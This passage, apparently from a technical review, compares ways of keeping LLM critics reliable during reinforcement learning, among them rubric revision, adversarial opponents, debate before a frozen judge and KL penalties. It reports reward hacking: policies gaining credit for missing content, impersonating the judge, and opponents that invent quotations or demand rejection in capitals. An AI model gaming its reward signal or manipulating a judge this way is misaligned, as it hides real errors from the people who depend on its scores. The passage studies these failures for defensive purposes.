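The model needed the preference data to judge responses well. Without it, the model scored only 62.39 on RewardBench, a test of picking the better response, while the separate critic scored 83.55. The headline RewardBench score of 85.15 is slightly misleading because it comes from a run without open-ended instructions, in which the model never trained on its own scores. That model scored just 31.43 on AlpacaEval. A run that combined self-scoring with preference data but left out reasoning problems is better evidence. It scored 84.70 on RewardBench, so self-scoring doesn't have to damage the model's judgment if the model also trains on outside labels.

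Those outside labels cover a fixed set of responses, so they don't measure how well the model judges its own latest responses. In URPO, every update to the policy also changes the critic, which makes it hard to use either role to correct the other.

### Revising the rubric

Sometimes the wording of the criteria is a bigger problem than the critic's weights. In an example from *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives, because schedules vary by region. One response only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the critic gives it credit for asking.

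Fan and Yoon call this Vacuous Credit. To measure it, they took 1,000 responses that the critic had credited and used GPT-5.5 to delete everything that met the relevant criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted only generic statements and kept the required content, the two models gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Deleting the required content rather than the generic statements therefore lowered the rate by only 11.1 and 25.2 percentage points.

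MetaRubric alternates between two loops. The inner loop trains the policy with GRPO. For each criterion, the critic separately scores whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is there and whether the evidence supports it. The criterion earns the lowest of the three scores, so 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 earn 0.2. The policy also earns reward if a small reader model can answer factual questions using only the response. Each prompt has a second version with one relevant fact changed, such as the patient's age, so a generic answer is less likely to succeed on both.

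The outer loop revises the rubric after each stage of policy training, beginning with the weights. Criteria with similar roles and importance form a group, and each criterion in the group has the weight

w = ω · e^τ, with τ ← τ + η(L − L̄)

Here ω is the base weight, which reflects the criterion's importance, τ is the group's adjustment (unrelated to Kendall's τ), L is the group's failure rate, L̄ is the average failure rate across groups, and η is the step size. If the policy fails 60% of a group's criteria, the average failure rate is 40%, and η is 0.5, the group's weights rise by about 11%. Limits on τ stop a minor criterion from outweighing an essential one.

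An LLM then proposes clearer wording for a criterion, for example replacing "considers the patient's location" with "asks for the patient's location". MetaRubric accepts the edit only if it brings the critic's verdicts on held-out responses closer to a reference panel's by more than a set margin. A separate review must confirm that the edit preserves the original requirement. The method therefore needs fresh panel verdicts, though not necessarily human ones.

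These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Training method | PubMedQA (%) | HealthBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 8.83 |
| GRPO with a fixed critic | 72.4 | 10.56 |
| Dr. GRPO | 76.6 | 13.28 |
| MetaRubric | 78.4 | 13.02 |
| MetaRubric without rubric changes | – | 9.85 |
| New run with MetaRubric's final rubric | – | 9.04 |

Without the rubric changes, MetaRubric did worse than plain GRPO on HealthBench-Hard, so the changes seem to matter. But Dr. GRPO, which changes the policy update and not the rubric, did about as well as full MetaRubric. On PubMedQA, where answers are labeled, MetaRubric beat plain GRPO by 6.0 to 20.4 points across three models, but the best alternative algorithm by only 0.2 to 1.8.

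In the last row, a new policy trained on the final rubric recovered only 5% of MetaRubric's gain. On a dental imaging benchmark, the figure was 20.7%. Fan and Yoon suggest that the order of revisions matters, because late revisions target the mistakes of a well-trained policy and may not suit a new one. That's plausible, but they ran each configuration only once.

### Adding an opponent

A critic can miss a flaw that it would recognise if someone pointed it out, so another remedy is to train an opponent to look for flaws.

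#### An opponent with an outside check

In RLAC, which Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, introduced, the opponent reads a response and names one thing that is probably wrong with it. This could be a date in a biography or an input that would break a program. An external validator checks that single point. If the response fails, the opponent earns 1 and the policy earns 0, and if it passes, the rewards are reversed. (Wu and colleagues call the opponent a critic, but it doesn't score the response.)

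The logic is that a response is fully correct only if it passes the hardest check anyone could choose. If R(y, c) is 1 when response y passes check c and 0 otherwise, the training problem is

max over policies, min over opponents, of the average R(y, c)

If the critic always found an error when a response contained one, checking only the claim it picked would be as strict as checking every claim. On eight-sentence biographies, RLAC raised the factual precision of Qwen3-8B from 0.653 to 0.889 with 77,000 validator calls. A method that checked every claim reached 0.867 with 439,000 calls, and a policy trained on a fixed reward model reached only 0.723.

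Wu and colleagues also froze the opponent to see whether it had to keep learning. On programming tasks, the share of the frozen opponent's proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds. With continued training, the share stayed above 39%. The effect on the final policy was smaller. It scored 92.1% on the HumanEval programming test with the frozen opponent and 93.3% with the trained one, a difference of about two problems.

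With Qwen3-4B, precision on biographies was slightly higher with the frozen opponent (0.825) than with the trained one (0.817), partly because the policy wrote less. It included about 18 correct facts per biography with the frozen opponent and about 22 with the trained one.

RLAC needs no human labels during training, but it depends heavily on the validator. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, precision fell from 0.619 before training to 0.607 after. The method suits tasks where a program or a reference work can check individual claims, which excludes many of the tasks developers use LLM critics for.

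#### Debate before a fixed judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), used an opponent without an outside validator. The policy was a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The critic, called the judge, was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and stayed frozen throughout.

The policy solves a mathematics problem. The same model, with a different prompt, then acts as an opponent and argues that the solution is wrong. The judge reads both texts and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six of the votes favour the solution, it receives a reward of 0.75 and the opponent receives 0.25. Both rewards update the shared model. Training uses no ground-truth labels, and after training the model only needs to produce the solution.

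The best accuracy that each method reached on held-out problems was as follows:

| Training reward | Peak accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63 |
| Judge with an opponent | 74.74 |
| Answer key | 77.30 |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the answer key (2.11 of 4.67 points). It helped more after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the policy's solutions impersonated the judge or an opponent. With debate, accuracy levelled off and the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer.

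This matters for tasks without an answer key, because the developers can't easily tell when accuracy has peaked. But the comparison of the two methods over time isn't quite fair, since the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower and only half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems. Slower training could explain some of the stability. In preliminary experiments, though, frozen opponents did no better than the judge alone, which suggests that training the opponent did contribute.

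The opponent can also exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post accompanying the paper, reports that accuracy collapsed in early runs without a limit on the length of the opponent's argument. The successful runs limited it to between 50 and 150 words, but the opponent still used bold text and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution. A short limit may also prevent the opponent from explaining a subtle error properly.

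When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and restricting it to fewer than 50 words, the opponent began inventing quotations from the solution. When the policy was allowed to reply to the criticism, accuracy rose to nearly that of ordinary debate with the stronger judge. In a separate experiment, the team used ground-truth labels to reward the opponent for persuading the judge of the true verdict, and the opponent learned slowly. This suggests that training a model to argue honestly may be harder than training it to attack.

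### Limiting the policy with a KL penalty

A KL penalty restrains the policy rather than changing the critic. In the earlier example with three types of output, the number of rounds corresponds to 1/β. A β of 0.5 stops the policy after two rounds, when 90% of its outputs are correct, while a β of 1/30 lets it continue to round 30, when only 48% are correct.

The right β prevents the decline, but finding it requires gold labels. With the slightly better critic from that example, which never favoured wrong outputs over correct ones, a β of 0.5 would have stopped the policy at 92% accuracy when it could have reached 96%.

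Wu and colleagues write that training on a learned reward model often needs a KL penalty to avoid collapse, though the penalty also limits exploration. Earlier experimental results were less encouraging. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early, and in the Meta and Yale study it didn't prevent exploitation.

Several policies also improved while moving far from the starting model. R2M's policies moved further than those trained on the frozen reward model, and did better. In the biography runs, precision rose with KL under RLAC, while under the fixed reward model KL rose without a matching gain in precision. URPO used no KL penalty. These results suggest that developers can allow more movement when the reward is better. They don't show that a penalty is useless with a fixed critic, because these methods also changed the reward.

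Cooper does use a penalty, but a loose one, because it resets the reference model at every iteration. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run also reset its reference model repeatedly.

### The main objection to updating the critic

A critic that changes along with the policy can learn the same errors. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues argue that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often develop the same blind spots. This is part of a general hypothesis, and they don't measure how often it happens. Summary quality dropped when Huang and colleagues updated the reward model on its own rankings, which is consistent with this concern but doesn't establish the cause.

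Changing the critic also makes scores from different stages hard to compare, although rescoring the new outputs with the old critic helps. If the average reward rises from 0.60 to 0.70 after an update and the old critic gives the new outputs 0.63, then 0.03 of the rise comes from the change in the outputs and 0.07 from the change in the critic. This calculation needs no labels as long as developers keep the old critic, but it doesn't show which critic is right.

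Developers usually keep a fixed set of labelled cases and test the critic on them after every update to it. If the new critic is more lenient or less accurate on those cases, they can reject the update. Labels from outside the training loop also make it easier to detect errors that the critic and the policy share, because neither model can change the labels.

The ICLR 2026 paper *When Rubrics Backfire* shows how this reply can fail. It reports that natural-looking edits to a judge's rubric passed standard validation and preserved benchmark performance, yet cut accuracy in other target domains by up to 27.9%. Policies trained on the judge's preferences acquired the same bias. The edits could preserve the criteria themselves, so a review of the criteria's meaning, like the one in MetaRubric, might not catch the problem.

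A fixed set can't detect such damage in a domain it leaves out, and it can miss the damage even when it includes the domain. If that domain makes up a tenth of the cases and accuracy there falls by 28 points, overall accuracy falls by only 2.8 points. A gain of about 3 points on the remaining cases would hide the loss.

When developers test many edits to the critic's rubric, useless ones can also pass by luck. Suppose each edit changes whether the critic is right on about 20 of 200 cases, and the developers accept it if the critic gains at least five correct verdicts overall. An edit that is as likely to break a verdict as to fix one would pass about 16% of the time. Of 20 such edits, about three would enter the rubric.

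The fixed set is still worth keeping because it lets developers compare versions of the critic directly. Before accepting an update, they should also label fresh outputs from the current policy, report accuracy separately for each domain, and set aside some cases that they don't use to choose edits.

### Matching remedies to failures

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Fresh labels or checks | New risk |
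|---|---|---|---|
| R2M | The reward model doesn't adapt as the policy changes | None; it uses its own rankings | Reinforces its own mistakes |
| Cooper | A fixed critic accepts wrong answers, while a rule rejects correct ones in unfamiliar formats | Reference answers and rule checks | No critic update on problems the policy never solves |
| URPO | The policy outgrows a separate, fixed critic | Outside preference data and reasoning problems with known answers | Policy and critic share errors |
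| MetaRubric | Vague criteria earn credit for missing content, or weights neglect common mistakes | Reference panel verdicts on held-out responses | Edits reduce accuracy outside the validation set |
| RLAC | A policy learns to evade a fixed reward model, or full checking costs too much | Validator checks on the points the opponent chooses | Validator errors mislead both models |
| Debate | The judge misses flaws that an opponent could point out | None for training | The opponent exploits the judge |
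| KL penalty | The policy moves too far towards outputs that the critic overrates | None for the penalty, but gold labels to choose its weight | Blocks real improvement, or is too weak to stop exploitation |
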